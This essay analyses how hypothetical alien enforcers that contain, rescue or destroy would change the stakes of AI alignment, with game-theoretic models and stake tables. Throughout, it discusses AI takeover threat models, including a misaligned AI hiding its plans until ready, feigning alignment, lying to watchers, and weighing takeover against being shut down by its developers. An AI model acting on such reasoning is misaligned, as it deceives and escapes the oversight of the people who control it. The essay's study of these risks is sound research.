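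*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a way for humans to survive even if an AI doesn't care about them. In its model, a selfish and more powerful AI decides whether to trade with people or steal from them. If it takes too much, people flee and its future income falls, so it takes only part of what they produce. People can also threaten to produce only enough for themselves, which forces a patient AI to pay them in advance. The model gives little reason to expect survival if people have nowhere to flee, as might happen after a takeover of the whole planet. It also depends on the AI wanting something that people make, which is doubtful once it has robots that can do the same work.

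The disagreement is mostly about whether training would give an AI even a weak concern for the people who already exist, and whether that concern would last as the AI became more capable. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence. A reader who accepted the outline of Greenblatt's argument still gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little. Certainty about extinction is hard to justify because sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources, but we still don't know how often an AI would choose to spare them.

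Public estimates of extinction can mislead here because they usually include the possibility that no takeover happens. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This is compatible with Greenblatt's 25 percent, which applies only if AIs have taken over.

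By Greenblatt's figures, an enforcer certain to sterilise Earth after a takeover would roughly double the expected deaths from a takeover, from half of humanity to all of it, and raise the chance that a takeover leads to extinction from 25 percent to 100 percent. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would add almost nothing to either figure.

The interdict could change these odds. It would make Earth a larger share of what a confined AI could use, though leaving Earth its sunlight would still mean giving up only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would hurry to use up Earth because galaxies are moving out of reach, but an AI that could not leave the Solar System would not have that reason to hurry. An AI that expected the enforcer to destroy it whatever it did would also have no reason to keep humans alive in the hope of a later reward from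 aliens.

### Which strikes are a cost of misalignment

An enforcer could attack in response to an AI takeover, before anyone had finished building an advanced AI, or without knowing whether the AI was aligned. Only an attack in response to a takeover would require alignment to have failed.

The view requires an enforcer that would wait for a misaligned AI to seize Earth or launch its first probes, and would leave humanity alone if alignment succeeded. The threat would then make alignment more important by *rF*, as calculated above. The increase would be large if many people survived takeovers in good conditions and small if few did.

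An enforcer might instead attack before the AI existed. Turchin describes hidden alien machines that wait for a civilization to cross some unknown threshold, which might be an early step towards self-improving AI, and then destroy it. Such machines evidently do not attack planets merely for having life, since oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has made life here detectable for hundreds of millions of years. However, the lack of an attack so far offers little reassurance, because nobody would be alive to consider the question if humanity had already crossed the threshold.

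Such an attack would kill careful developers along with reckless ones. If it has probability *p*, the good and bad futures both become less likely by the same proportion, and the expected stakes, viewed from today, fall from *A* − *F* to (1 − *p*)(*A* − *F*). The danger comes from approaching advanced AI at all, so it is a reason not to build advanced AI. Making the AI safer would reduce the risk of attack only if the enforcer could see the effort and took it into account.

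The impartial aliens that Baum and colleagues describe might destroy Earth, but only if they doubted that humanity could change course. They would find little reassurance in Axios's report that Hubinger said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

An enforcer might also attack any advanced AI because it could not tell an aligned one from a misaligned one, or did not care about the difference. Distance would make them especially hard to tell apart. Turchin, drawing on a study of interstellar deterrence by J. M. Korhonen, notes that by the time an attack arrives, the attacker's information is out of date by at least twice the time light takes to cross the distance. Aliens 100 light-years away who looked at Earth in 2026 would see it as it was in 1926, and nothing they launched could arrive before 2126. By then, humans might long since have succeeded or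 failed at alignment. Even a nearby enforcer might be unable to rule out that a cooperative AI was only pretending to be aligned.

If an aligned AI and a misaligned one were equally likely to provoke an attack, the stakes would again shrink to (1 − *p*)(*A* − *F*), because humanity would have more to lose in the attack if alignment had succeeded. If the attack were certain, Earth would be destroyed whether or not alignment succeeded, and alignment would matter for Earth only through what happened before the attack.

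An enforcer that could not judge an AI's goals might still be able to observe its actions. Suppose that it attacked anyone who sent probes beyond the Solar System. People with an aligned AI could decide not to send any, whereas a misaligned AI that wanted more resources might take the risk. Attacks would then mostly follow failures of alignment. A capable misaligned AI might also recognise the danger and send no probes, in which case the enforcer would not attack, but the AI could still harm the people living under it.

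## The view that enforcers would act before humanity is lost

The hopeful view is that an enforcer would step in before a misaligned AI had taken over Earth, when the AI would be easier to stop. People would then survive an alignment failure that would otherwise have taken away their future. The enforcer would have to be in or near the Solar System already, since help from another star would take years to arrive.

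### Why superintelligence might bring aliens out of hiding

Suppose astronomers have found no aliens because the aliens are nearby and hiding. The aliens would most naturally step in when humans came close to building superintelligent AI, because humans will probably be able to build it before they can travel to other stars. Today's spacecraft would take tens of thousands of years to reach the nearest star, and none can copy itself. A superintelligent AI might soon design far better ones. Aliens who had not felt threatened by human rockets or nuclear weapons might therefore see AI as the first human technology that could hurt them.

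Even after a long period of hiding, the aliens could still intervene in human affairs. Vinding suggests that they might generally prefer to stay hidden but interfere when they had enough to gain, for instance to prevent a nuclear war that would ruin their study of a young civilization.

Turchin argues that self-protection would give aliens enough reason to act, even if they were not kind. A civilization that had aligned its own superintelligence would also have reason to spread quickly, to reach others before they released misaligned ones. By the same reasoning, if humanity solved alignment and found no enforcer, it might become one.

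One version of the argument tentatively puts the chance of rescue at 95 percent if advanced aliens exist and are close enough to help. That figure is a guess, and it is more believable as the chance that aliens would stop the AI than as the chance that they would save people, since they might stop the AI by destroying Earth.

The rescue view also needs an explanation for why astronomers do not see stars going dark as aliens use their energy. The enforcer might leave most of its territory untouched, like Vinding's quiet expansionists. Otherwise it would have to falsify what human telescopes record, and humans would be living in something close to a simulation.

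Timing is a more serious difficulty. An enforcer has to act before the takeover to save humanity, but it can protect its own region by acting any time before the AI's probes get away. A cautious enforcer might still act early, since an AI could hide its plans until it was ready to carry them out. An enforcer with overwhelming force could rescue humanity easily, but it would have less reason to hurry because it could safely wait until humans had lost control.

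Enforcers might also protect people without acting, if an AI feared that they were watching. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, an essay that proposes broadcasting a warning into space, describes an AI deciding whether to seize Earth, knowing that the attempt might get it destroyed. The AI will accept less risk if it expects to gain less. If aliens had received a warning not to run any code sent from Earth, the AI could expect to spread more slowly, and a takeover would be slightly less attractive. A commenter who supports the proposal compares it to shouting out of an open window that there is a killer in the room, without knowing whether the police are outside, in the hope that the killer will worry that they are.

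Critics in the same discussion replied that a signal would need enormous energy to reach anyone, and that any aliens close enough to matter would already know about Earth. Neither point rules out deterrence, because an AI could worry about hidden aliens whether or not anyone had sent a message. But deterrence would require the AI to believe that the aliens would punish a takeover. If it thought they objected only to expansion, it could seize Earth and stay there.

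### A government that only restricts technology

A more specific version of the rescue view imagines a very old government run by machines. In this scenario, a civilization came to fear that advanced technology would destroy it. It built an AI to limit technological development, permanently and unobtrusively, in every civilization the AI reached, including the builders' own. Self-copying probes then carried the AI from star to star.

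The builders would follow much later and more slowly, since they had given up the technology needed to keep pace. The galaxy could then contain ancient aliens who travel between the stars with fairly modest equipment, supervised by far more capable machines that humans might never notice.

If this scenario is correct, humans might build very capable AI systems, but something will stop them before they develop an unrestricted superintelligence of their own.

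The person who proposed the scenario considers it unlikely but not impossible. The builders would need to understand alignment well enough to keep an AI to one narrow task forever, and they would have to use that skill in a way that gave up most of what they could have achieved. A species that had barely survived an accident with its own AI might make that choice, but it is hard to see why most species would.

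If such a government worked perfectly, alignment would hardly matter. Nobody on Earth would build a superintelligence, so humanity would have the same limited future whether or not it had solved alignment. Let *A* and *F* again be the values of success and failure without interference. If the government has probability *c* of stopping humans from building superintelligence, the stakes fall from *A* − *F* to (1 − *c*)(*A* − *F*). At *c* = 0.9, they fall by 90 percent.

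Under a selective enforcer, success would keep its full value, and failure would lead to *R* whenever the rescue worked. If *c* is now the chance that the rescue works, the stakes are *A* − *F* − *c*(*R* − *F*). They are lower than without an enforcer if people would be better off under the enforcer's limits than under the AI. For someone concerned with people alive today, *R* might be close to *A*, and the reduction could be very large. But for someone who gives full weight to the reachable cosmos, *R* might be tiny compared with *A*, and most of the stakes would remain even if the rescue were certain to work.

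Both calculations assume that the limit is low enough to protect people. An AI below the limit, especially one with many copies working together, might be able to take over Earth while posing no danger to an old civilization. A government concerned with the safety of the galaxy could allow such an AI. The AI's alignment would then matter to humans as much as if that government did not exist.

### Why an uneventful wait proves little

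By October 2026, AI systems had continued to become more capable without visible outside interference, and nobody had built an unrestricted superintelligence. We should expect to see this both if a hidden government sets a limit that humans have not reached and if no such government exists.

Progress in AI is evidence against enforcers that would have acted by now. Suppose, for illustration, that the development from the first electronic computers to superintelligence has ten stages, that an enforcer would be equally likely to act at any of them, and that humans have completed six without intervention. Someone who initially saw a 10 percent chance that such an enforcer exists should now put the chance at about 4 percent. But if the enforcer would act only at the tenth stage, completing the first six is no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

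People might not recognise an intervention even if one had happened. Developers do not fully understand why a model learns some abilities and not others, so subtle sabotage could look like an ordinary failed experiment. This makes the idea of a hidden government harder to disprove, but not more likely. Technical problems and human decisions already explain delays in AI development, so a delay is not evidence of aliens.

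People would survive a rescue and might notice something strange, so the lack of convincing reports of interference is better evidence against rescuers than against destroyers. This evidence is weak if the rescuers are good at hiding, or if humans have not yet done anything that would require a rescue.

Building an unrestricted superintelligence would refute the prediction, but if that AI were misaligned, people would find out that no help was coming only once they needed it.

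### Whether hidden aliens would be good news

Yudkowsky is confident that there is no alien rescuer near Earth, though he might be expected to welcome any sign of one, since he thinks a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In 2023, he bet $150,000 against $1,000 that no past UFO sighting would prove within five years to have an origin that would overturn his worldview. At those odds, he would lose money on average only if the chance of such a discovery exceeded about one in 150.

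He added that if he learned for certain that he would lose the bet, without learning why, he would cry with "happiness and relief and hope". He explained that his view of the world was grim, so anything that shattered it would be good news in expectation. He was talking about any such discovery, not predicting that aliens would save us.

Vinding replied that he did not understand why the news would be so welcome. He argued that unless Yudkowsky already expected a future far worse than death, the discovery could make the future look much worse. UFOs of alien origin would not rule out terrible outcomes such as future wars between galaxies. He also suggested that large-scale hiding might even be weak evidence of hostility, since civilizations could be hiding from one another.

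Their disagreement depends on how bad the future could get. If human extinction is almost certain and about the worst possible outcome, nearly any surprise improves the outlook. If some futures are much worse than extinction, a surprise could make them more likely, and news of aliens would be good only if the added chance of rescue outweighed this danger. Yudkowsky's hope makes most sense to someone very pessimistic about alignment and not very worried about extreme suffering. Someone who thought humans had a good chance of solving alignment themselves would have less to gain from a rescuer and more to lose from an enforcer that limited humanity.

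*A case for interest in UAPs* (unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs) gives another reason to welcome aliens, even if they do nothing. It appeals to the "great filter", the idea that life almost always fails at some step on the way to becoming a civilization that spreads through space. Advanced aliens would show that at least one other species had passed this filter, which the essay takes as a reason to be much more confident that humanity will survive.

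That evidence would be much weaker if the visitors were machines that had replaced their makers, because their arrival would not show that the species that built them had survived. Even living visitors could be a rare exception among thousands of failures. The same essay lists aliens as a possible threat, because they might be looking for habitable planets to colonise.

Yudkowsky's statement about UFOs gives another reason to doubt that aliens would rescue humanity. In the version reproduced in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023), he argues that if aliens wanted to help Earth and had no wish to hide, people would not be dying of cancer. Any aliens watching Earth have evidently allowed a great deal of preventable suffering. They might still stop an AI that threatened them or ended their study of humanity, but general concern for human welfare would not explain their behaviour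 so far.

### The price of rescue

Stopping one AI would not keep humanity safe for long, because people would still have the knowledge and computers they used to build it, and somebody would probably try again. The enforcer would have to keep watch indefinitely, take away the means of building such systems, or give people a safe alternative. A permanent limit on technology looks more likely than a single intervention.

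The limit could reach well beyond superintelligence. An enforcer that could not reliably tell safe AI from dangerous AI might restrict powerful computers in general, including those people would have used for medicine or science. People alive today would probably accept that in exchange for their lives. The loss would be much larger if Soares is right that humanity needs superintelligent AI to have a truly great future. The economist Wim Naudé recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution and maintaining economic growth until humanity can create artificial general intelligence and expand into the galaxy. A government that restricted technology would close off that path.

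Humanity would also depend on a power whose goals it could not check. If the enforcer's rules were harmful, people might have no way to appeal. An irrevocable machine government could not correct its mistakes even if its builders wanted it to. If enforcement broke down after a thousand years, humans would suddenly be free to build superintelligence but would have no experience aligning systems that advanced.

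Someone who expects human-built AI to be misaligned might still accept this dependence. *Warning Aliens* draws on an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about whether to listen for alien messages when humans are about to build an unfriendly superintelligence. If the message comes from a misaligned alien AI, humanity was doomed anyway. If the aliens succeeded at alignment, their message might offer the only escape. The essay concludes that people might rationally prefer to let the aliens' friendly AI dominate Earth rather than let their own AI destroy them. That preference makes sense only if the alien AI is also friendly to humans, and an AI that perfectly served its makers might not care about anyone else.

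Even a benevolent enforcer would change how people could influence the future. Vinding's *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens* considers the possibility that humanity's main influence would come through its effect on nearby aliens. In that case, the aliens' decisions after watching humanity would matter more than what people built or settled.

People might also work less hard on alignment. *Forget artificial intelligence, aliens may usurp humanity instead* (2026) quotes Jehan Azad's observation that people work harder in a competition they think they can win and less hard when they expect to lose. Humans working on alignment are not competing with aliens, so a closer comparison is with people who take more risks because they believe they are insured. AI developers who relied on a rescue would make takeovers more likely, even if no enforcer existed.

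## Whether enforcers would contain, rescue or destroy

An enforcer's response to a dangerous AI would depend on why it was watching Earth, how early it saw the danger, how precise its weapons were and whether it feared other watchers. Nobody can observe any of these, but humanity's survival so far rules out some possibilities, and game theory shows how much the argument for attacking first depends on its assumptions.

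### What Earth is worth to a watcher

An enforcer might spare Earth because it is worth studying. Vinding's *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens* calls this the info gain motive and treats it as the most likely single reason for aliens to be here. Civilizations are probably rare, so a watcher would learn a lot from each one about how civilizations develop. It could use that knowledge much later, when it met rival civilizations expanding through space. It could also simulate those rivals, but real histories would make the simulations more accurate. Studying even species and cultures that never became powerful would help it estimate how common such rivals are.

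The same motive would explain why the watchers hide, since researchers who disturb their subjects distort the results. It would also give them a reason to prevent nuclear war, because they would learn more about future rivals from civilizations that survived. Turchin likewise expects a "space zoo" to improve humanity's chances of survival, but warns that people might find the aliens' help ethically unacceptable.

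This reasoning works better for nuclear war than for an AI takeover. A nuclear war might leave the watchers with nothing to study, but a takeover would give them a new subject, the AI, which they might find more useful than humans. Vinding thinks any aliens advanced enough to reach Earth would most likely be artificial or redesigned beyond their original form. A watcher preparing to meet rivals like that could learn a great deal from seeing a machine take power from its makers, and it would only have to contain the AI and keep watching.

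A watcher interested only in information would therefore rescue humans if it expected to learn more from them than from the AI. It might expect this if it had already seen many takeovers and very few species that solved alignment.

### When study gives way to removal

Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, argues that curiosity would protect a young civilization only for a while. He applies the instrumental convergence thesis to aliens, but he expects them to seek information rather than raw materials, because moving materials between stars takes more resources than producing them at home. Other civilizations are a rich source of information but also the most serious threat. Lane imagines an alien search programme led by Explorers, who mainly want to learn, and Defenders, who mainly want to stay safe. Both would support secret observation.

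The Defenders would have reasons to worry about even a very weak planet. Its technology might suddenly advance, and Lane thinks artificial general intelligence would greatly increase this danger. Its inhabitants might also reveal the Defenders' location to a stronger civilization, on purpose or by accident. A civilization that expected to survive for an extremely long time might treat a danger a million years away as humans treat one a century away.

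Lane sketches a strategy that would satisfy both groups. Self-copying probes would spread throughout the Galaxy's disc. Each would monitor a region 100 light-years in radius and send further probes to planets that might produce a civilization. Each of these would first judge how dangerous its planet was, then collect information for as long as that was safe. If the planet advanced too far, the probe would end the threat.

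Lane mostly treats the enforcers' decision as a choice between watching a civilization and destroying it. But he also predicts that watchers would try to control humanity's most advanced weapons if they could do so without open hostility. Watchers who could do that might be able to disable an AI in the same way.

An AI takeover would not reassure watchers of this kind. Lane notes that a superintelligence might destroy its makers and still pose the same threat to the rest of the galaxy. An aligned superintelligence might not reassure them either, because in his account the danger comes from what a civilization can do.

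Vinding, in *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, describes a similar change from study to intervention. He suggests that technology will eventually reach physical limits, and that a young civilization could then compete with a much older one. The older civilization would take a growing interest in the younger one as it approached those limits, and might then have to halt the younger one's development permanently. Vinding estimates that human computing could reach the limits within about 250 years at current growth rates. A superintelligent AI might reach them much sooner.

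The older civilization could halt a younger one's development without killing anyone, by banning the necessary technology. It would have a reason to choose a ban over killing if it still valued what it could learn from the people. Lane compares a civilization to a well that keeps producing new knowledge. However, he also says watchers could record everything of potential value and send it home. The more complete their archive, the less they would lose by destroying the civilization.

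### What humanity's survival rules out

Vinding argues that if watchers had cared above all about preventing threats from Earth, they would presumably have removed the danger long ago. For hundreds of millions of years, Earth had animals but nobody who could resist. A commenter in the forum discussion *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?* makes the related point that hostile aliens expanding through space would not wait for a message before attacking.

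Humanity's survival so far is evidence against enforcers that destroy young biospheres, but it doesn't help distinguish enforcers that protect civilizations from those that wait for a technological threshold before destroying them. Suppose an enforcer has been near Earth since before the first animals. Someone initially gives a 40 percent chance that it destroys young biospheres, a 30 percent chance that it waits for a technological threshold and then destroys the planet, and a 30 percent chance that it protects civilizations. The first kind would have left no humans, so ruling it out raises the other two possibilities to 50 percent each. Their relative odds don't change because both kinds of enforcer would have left Earth alone until now.

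Humanity's survival is evidence that aliens who sterilise planets have not been here all along, because if they had, there would be no humans. This is true even though nobody could have observed the alternative. Survival is not evidence about the galaxy as a whole, since we would see just what we see now if aliens had sterilised a thousand planets and missed Earth. It is also weaker evidence against an enforcer that arrived recently or watches from far away. Turchin notes that only stars within a few hundred light-years could have received radio waves or other signs of human technology.

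Destroyers that wait before acting remain possible, such as the dormant machines that Turchin calls "berserkers", after those in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction. If they react promptly, then nothing humans have done so far can have been enough to trigger them, including building nuclear weapons and sending spacecraft out of the Solar System. Self-improving AI and self-copying probes are obvious candidates for triggers. Humans might therefore first encounter the enforcer just when alignment mattered most.

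Turchin cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong that found deadly probes unlikely, because humans still exist and astronomers see no wars between probes. Human survival is poor evidence against probes that wait before attacking. The absence of wars is better evidence that several civilizations haven't released such probes, but if one civilization released them first, its probes might have no rivals to fight.

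Evidence of a past rescue could help distinguish a protector from a destroyer that has not yet acted. Vinding suggests looking at reports from missile officers that UFOs interfered with nuclear weapons. Turchin is more sceptical of UFO reports and says even nuclear weapons officers can hallucinate or believe nonsense. A confirmed case would still be ambiguous, because the watchers might have disabled the weapons for their own safety.

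### Early warning and precise weapons

Good intentions would not help much if an enforcer had only crude weapons. A distant enforcer would have old information and might have no better weapon than a fast projectile that could devastate the biosphere. Probes near Earth could intercept communications, take samples and respond much sooner. Lane adds that they would need authority to act on their own. Consulting a home planet 1,000 light-years away would take 2,000 years.

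Nearby probes might also be able to act precisely enough to corrupt an AI during training or disable its computers without harming anyone. Vinding speculates that a one-metre probe could hold more computing power than all of Earth has today. He expects an advanced civilization's probes to be far more powerful than a self-improving AI whose technology was millions of years behind.

This would become harder with time. A new AI might run in a few data centres, but after a takeover it could have factories and hidden copies across the planet. If technology has a limit, the AI might eventually reach it, and the enforcer's only advantage would then be its greater resources. The enforcer could still keep the AI confined, but it would have to guard it indefinitely.

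The likely responses then depend on both timing and precision:

| Enforcer's methods | Before a takeover | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Disable the AI or prevent people from building it, which would rescue humanity | Confine the AI or destroy it while sparing any survivors |
| Crude | Destroy a civilization that might have solved alignment, or wait | Sterilise Earth, or intercept whatever leaves |

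An enforcer's motive matters least if it acts early and uses precise methods. Motive matters more after a takeover, because survivors would depend on the enforcer valuing them enough to accept the extra risk of leaving their planet intact.

### The case for striking first

Fear could lead even a curious or friendly enforcer to attack. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* compares the universe to a forest of armed hunters who shoot any other hunter they find. The argument assumes that civilizations cannot be sure of one another's intentions and that a weak civilization might suddenly become strong.

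*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé 2023) models a simple version of this decision as a game. Aliens who have discovered Earth can strike or do nothing. If they do nothing, Earth can then strike or do nothing. A civilization that is destroyed gets −1, the one that destroys it gets a positive payoff for removing a threat, and both get zero if neither strikes. The aliens should therefore strike, whatever they expect Earth to do.

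The payoffs guarantee this result, because peace is worth nothing and the aliens lose nothing by striking. Suppose instead that removing the threat is worth 1 to the aliens, being attacked is worth −1, and peace is worth 3 because they can continue to study humanity. If Earth would attack with probability *p*, doing nothing is worth 3(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 3 − 4*p*. This is more than the 1 they would get by striking when *p* is below one half. Naudé also acknowledges that aliens would be careful about striking, in case it revealed their location.

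Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that communication would not stop civilizations from fearing each other. To learn an unknown language, people have to see how its speakers use it in context, which they cannot do by exchanging signals between stars. Two civilizations that cannot understand each other may both choose the risk-dominant strategy, which is the safer choice when each is unsure what the other will do. This could lead them to destroy each other even if both would prefer peace, an outcome known as a Hobbesian trap.

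A watcher near Earth would have less trouble with translation, since it could observe people using their languages every day. Lane expects such watchers to know human languages, history and behaviour very well. They might still be unable to trust a superintelligent AI, because it could lie to them even if they understood its language.

A later paper, *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024), offers a more hopeful argument. If humans discovered one civilization nearby, they should expect many others still unseen. That would suggest that some mechanism prevents civilizations from attacking, and the trap would disappear if both sides assumed that the other was unlikely to strike. One possible mechanism is fear that a stronger civilization might see an attack and punish the attacker. An enforcer would then have to consider that risk before destroying Earth.

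### Witnesses that nobody has seen

In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) calculates how uncertain a civilization can be about unseen witnesses before the case for striking a neighbour fails. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments that Dam examined assumed that everyone knew who the players were. In Dam's model, a civilization wants to survive for as long as possible and has located a neighbour. It can strike the neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither. It can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby, and an unseen party might attack the civilization, help it or destroy the neighbour.

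The case for striking looks very strong in Dam's main example. The neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack at every step after the first, with a 99 percent chance of destroying the civilization each time. Each of the civilization's own strikes has a 90 percent chance of destroying the aggressor. The civilization also has a 10 percent chance of perishing from other causes at each step. Over three steps, it can expect to survive for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of 0.722 steps as long as nobody else acts.

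Now suppose that an unseen party destroys the aggressor immediately, so the strike was unnecessary. The unseen party, or another one, then helps the civilization if it held back and attacks it if it struck. In this worst case for striking, the civilization loses almost 0.9 steps by doing so. If *w* is the probability that an unseen party acts, striking is sure to remain the better choice only while

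(1 − *w*) × 0.722 ≥ *w* × 0.9.

This gives a threshold of about 0.445. The threshold falls over longer periods, unless unseen parties cannot help:

| Steps after the first | Threshold if unseen parties may help or harm | Threshold if they cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The fall to 0.039 comes from the value of a protector. Without one, the civilization still faces its ordinary 10 percent risk at every step, so the benefit of striking levels off at about 7.3 steps. A very capable protector could almost eliminate that risk, which would be worth up to 179 steps over 200 later steps. Even a 4 percent chance that an unseen party will act is then enough to put the case for striking in doubt.

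Dam proves that the threshold is below one half for every course of action, including collaboration, without further assumptions about the unseen parties. Extra assumptions can raise it. In the example with six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen party is close enough to respond before the fifth step. For collaboration, it can approach one if the civilization knows everything about its neighbour and no unseen party would help.

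Crossing the threshold means that at least one possible belief about the unseen parties would make another choice better than striking, but it does not make striking a mistake. Dam recommends no course, and the result is as much a problem for people who are sure that aliens would hold back as for those who are sure they would attack. The result does not apply to a civilization that knows every other choice would destroy it.

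Being noticed could sometimes protect an attacker. Dam describes a civilization whose strike reveals it to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once. A stronger enemy then becomes less confident that the civilization is still there and uses its only attack elsewhere. In Dam's example, the civilization threatens neither enemy, but it can expect to survive for 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it neither strikes nor reveals itself.

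### A contest between unequals

These games poorly describe an ancient enforcer facing a young AI. In Dam's example, striking is valuable because the aggressor can destroy the civilization. If the neighbour never attacks and nobody else is involved, striking gives the same expected survival as doing nothing. An enforcer that an AI could not yet hurt would have no immediate need to strike. It would mainly have to decide how long it could safely wait, and it would have more options than an all-out attack. It might also care about information or the safety of others.

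A powerful enforcer might not worry much about witnesses either. After policing a region for millions of years, it could reasonably believe it had found everyone there. Dam accepts that the chance of having missed someone could be extremely small, though never zero. If the enforcer saw less than a 0.039 chance that an unseen party would act, it would be under the threshold even in the example with 200 later steps. Lane is less willing to dismiss the danger, because a more advanced civilization could always arrive from another galaxy.

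An enforcer that shared Lane's concern would want to avoid attracting attention. Blowing up a planet or fighting a large war near the Sun would be much easier to notice than sabotaging a computer, so the enforcer would have a reason to act early and quietly. That would often be the best outcome for humans, but a quiet enforcer might still kill people, because an engineered disease could also be hard to notice from another star.

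Several enforcers might be slower to act than one. All of them would benefit if somebody stopped the AI, so each might leave the burden and risk to the others. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and Dam notes that Navarro and Pereau applied it to interstellar strikes in 2026. If the enforcers all waited too long, the AI could complete its takeover.

Dam's model may better describe the AI's own decision about whether to attack humanity. Before a takeover, humans might still be able to shut the AI down. Fear of a hidden enforcer could deter an AI that expected to keep running without a takeover. But if the AI knew that its developers would destroy it unless it took over, it would fall under Dam's exception, and that fear would make little difference.

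## The stakes calculated under different enforcers and different values

Nobody knows which of these responses an enforcer would choose, but a simple model shows how much the choice would affect the stakes. The numbers below are illustrative, so the formulas and the comparisons between them matter more than any single result.

### The model

The model uses four values and three probabilities:

- *H* is the value of humanity's survival, leaving out anything people might do beyond the Solar System.
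- *B* is the value of other life on Earth.
- *C* is the value of the reachable cosmos if humanity uses it well.
- *D* is the harm that a misaligned AI would do by expanding into the cosmos.
- *s* is the chance that humans survive a takeover.
- *r* is the chance that an enforcer sterilises Earth after alignment fails.
- *g* is the chance that an enforcer rescues humanity after alignment fails.

Both *C* and *D* compare expansion from Earth with no expansion from Earth. If aliens would otherwise have made good use of the space, *C* is smaller and *D* is larger.

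With no enforcer, success is worth *H* + *B* + *C*. If alignment fails, humans survive with probability *s*, other life survives, and the AI does its harm in space, so failure is worth *sH* + *B* − *D*. The stakes are therefore

(*H* + *B* + *C*) − (*sH* + *B* − *D*) = (1 − *s*)*H* + *C* + *D*.

*B* cancels because the model assumes that a takeover does not destroy other life on Earth.

An enforcer that restrains only misaligned AI prevents the harm *D* without changing the value of success, so the stakes fall to (1 − *s*)*H* + *C*. A total ban also removes *C* from the value of success, which reduces the stakes to (1 − *s*)*H*.

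Now suppose an enforcer with a total ban might also retaliate, sterilising Earth with probability *r* after a failure. Failure is then worth (1 − *r*)(*sH* + *B*). Subtracting this from *H* + *B* gives stakes of (1 − *s*)*H* + *r*(*sH* + *B*). The second term is the expected loss of surviving humans and other life to retaliation.

If the enforcer might rescue humanity instead, failure is worth *H* + *B* with probability *g* and *sH* + *B* otherwise. Failure then causes a loss of (1 − *s*)*H* only if there is no rescue, so the stakes are (1 − *g*)(1 − *s*)*H*.

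| Enforcer | Value of success | Value of failure | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *H* + *B* + *C* | *sH* + *B* − *D* | (1 − *s*)*H* + *C* + *D* |
| Contains misaligned AI only | *H* + *B* + *C* | *sH* + *B* | (1 − *s*)*H* + *C* |
| Bans all expansion | *H* + *B* | *sH* + *B* | (1 − *s*)*H* |
| Bans all expansion, may retaliate | *H* + *B* | (1 − *r*)(*sH* + *B*) | (1 − *s*)*H* + *r*(*sH* + *B*) |
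| Bans all expansion, may rescue | *H* + *B* | *g*(*H* + *B*) + (1 − *g*)(*sH* + *B*) | (1 − *g*)(1 − *s*)*H* |

### The same enforcers under four sets of values

Let *H* be 100, *B* be 5, *s* be 0.3, and *r* and *g* both be 0.5. Without an enforcer, a takeover reduces the value of Earth from 105 to 35. People who care about the cosmos set *C* at 10,000 and *D* at 1,000, and people who care only about Earth set both at zero.

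Setting *C* at 10,000 is cautious. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the reachable universe holds less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can currently observe, but that is still billions of galaxies. At a *C* of 10,000, all of them together are worth only a hundred times as much as humanity's survival at home. Anyone who gives a life in another galaxy the same weight as a life on Earth would probably choose a far larger number.

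People could also count only one of the two cosmic values. Someone who cares about humans wherever they live, but not about aliens or any minds an AI might create, would count *C* and set *D* at zero. Someone who wants to prevent harm in space, but sees no value in filling it with new lives, would count *D* and set *C* at zero.

| Enforcer | Earth only | Earth and human settlement | Earth and harm in space | All of these |
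|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10,070 | 1,070 | 11,070 |
| Contains misaligned AI only | 70 | 10,070 | 70 | 10,070 |
| Bans all expansion | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Bans all expansion, may retaliate | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Bans all expansion, may rescue | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

For someone who values only Earth, containment leaves the stakes unchanged, retaliation raises them by a quarter and rescue halves them. Containment also makes no difference to someone who cares only about humans, because it prevents harm to others without giving humanity back the space it lost. But for someone mainly worried about harm in space, containment lowers the stakes by more than 90 percent.

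The last three rows are the same for everyone because a total ban removes the cosmos from both futures. People who disagree about the value of distant galaxies would then have no reason to disagree about the stakes of alignment. For someone who counts everything, the stakes would fall by more than 99 percent, from 11,070 to 70.

A selective enforcer could also retaliate or attempt a rescue. If it contained misaligned AI and retaliated half the time, the stakes for someone who counts everything would be 10,087.5. If it attempted a rescue and the people it saved had to stay in the Solar System, the stakes would be 10,035, because humanity would still lose the cosmos if alignment failed. If the people it saved could later settle space as freely as if alignment had succeeded, the stakes would be 5,035.

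The model also assumes that rescued people live as well as they would have if alignment had succeeded. If the enforcer's restrictions after a rescue instead reduced *H* from 100 to 80, the stakes under a total ban would rise from 35 to 45.

### Survivors, neighbours and the length of the ban

The formulas treat survival as preserving all of *H*, but people living under a misaligned AI could lose much of what made their future valuable. Ryan Greenblatt stresses in his notes for Redwood Research that survivors would still be disempowered. *s* is therefore better read as the chance of survival multiplied by the share of *H* that survivors would keep. If they kept 40 percent of *H*, Greenblatt's rough guess of a 75 percent chance of survival would give the 0.3 used here.

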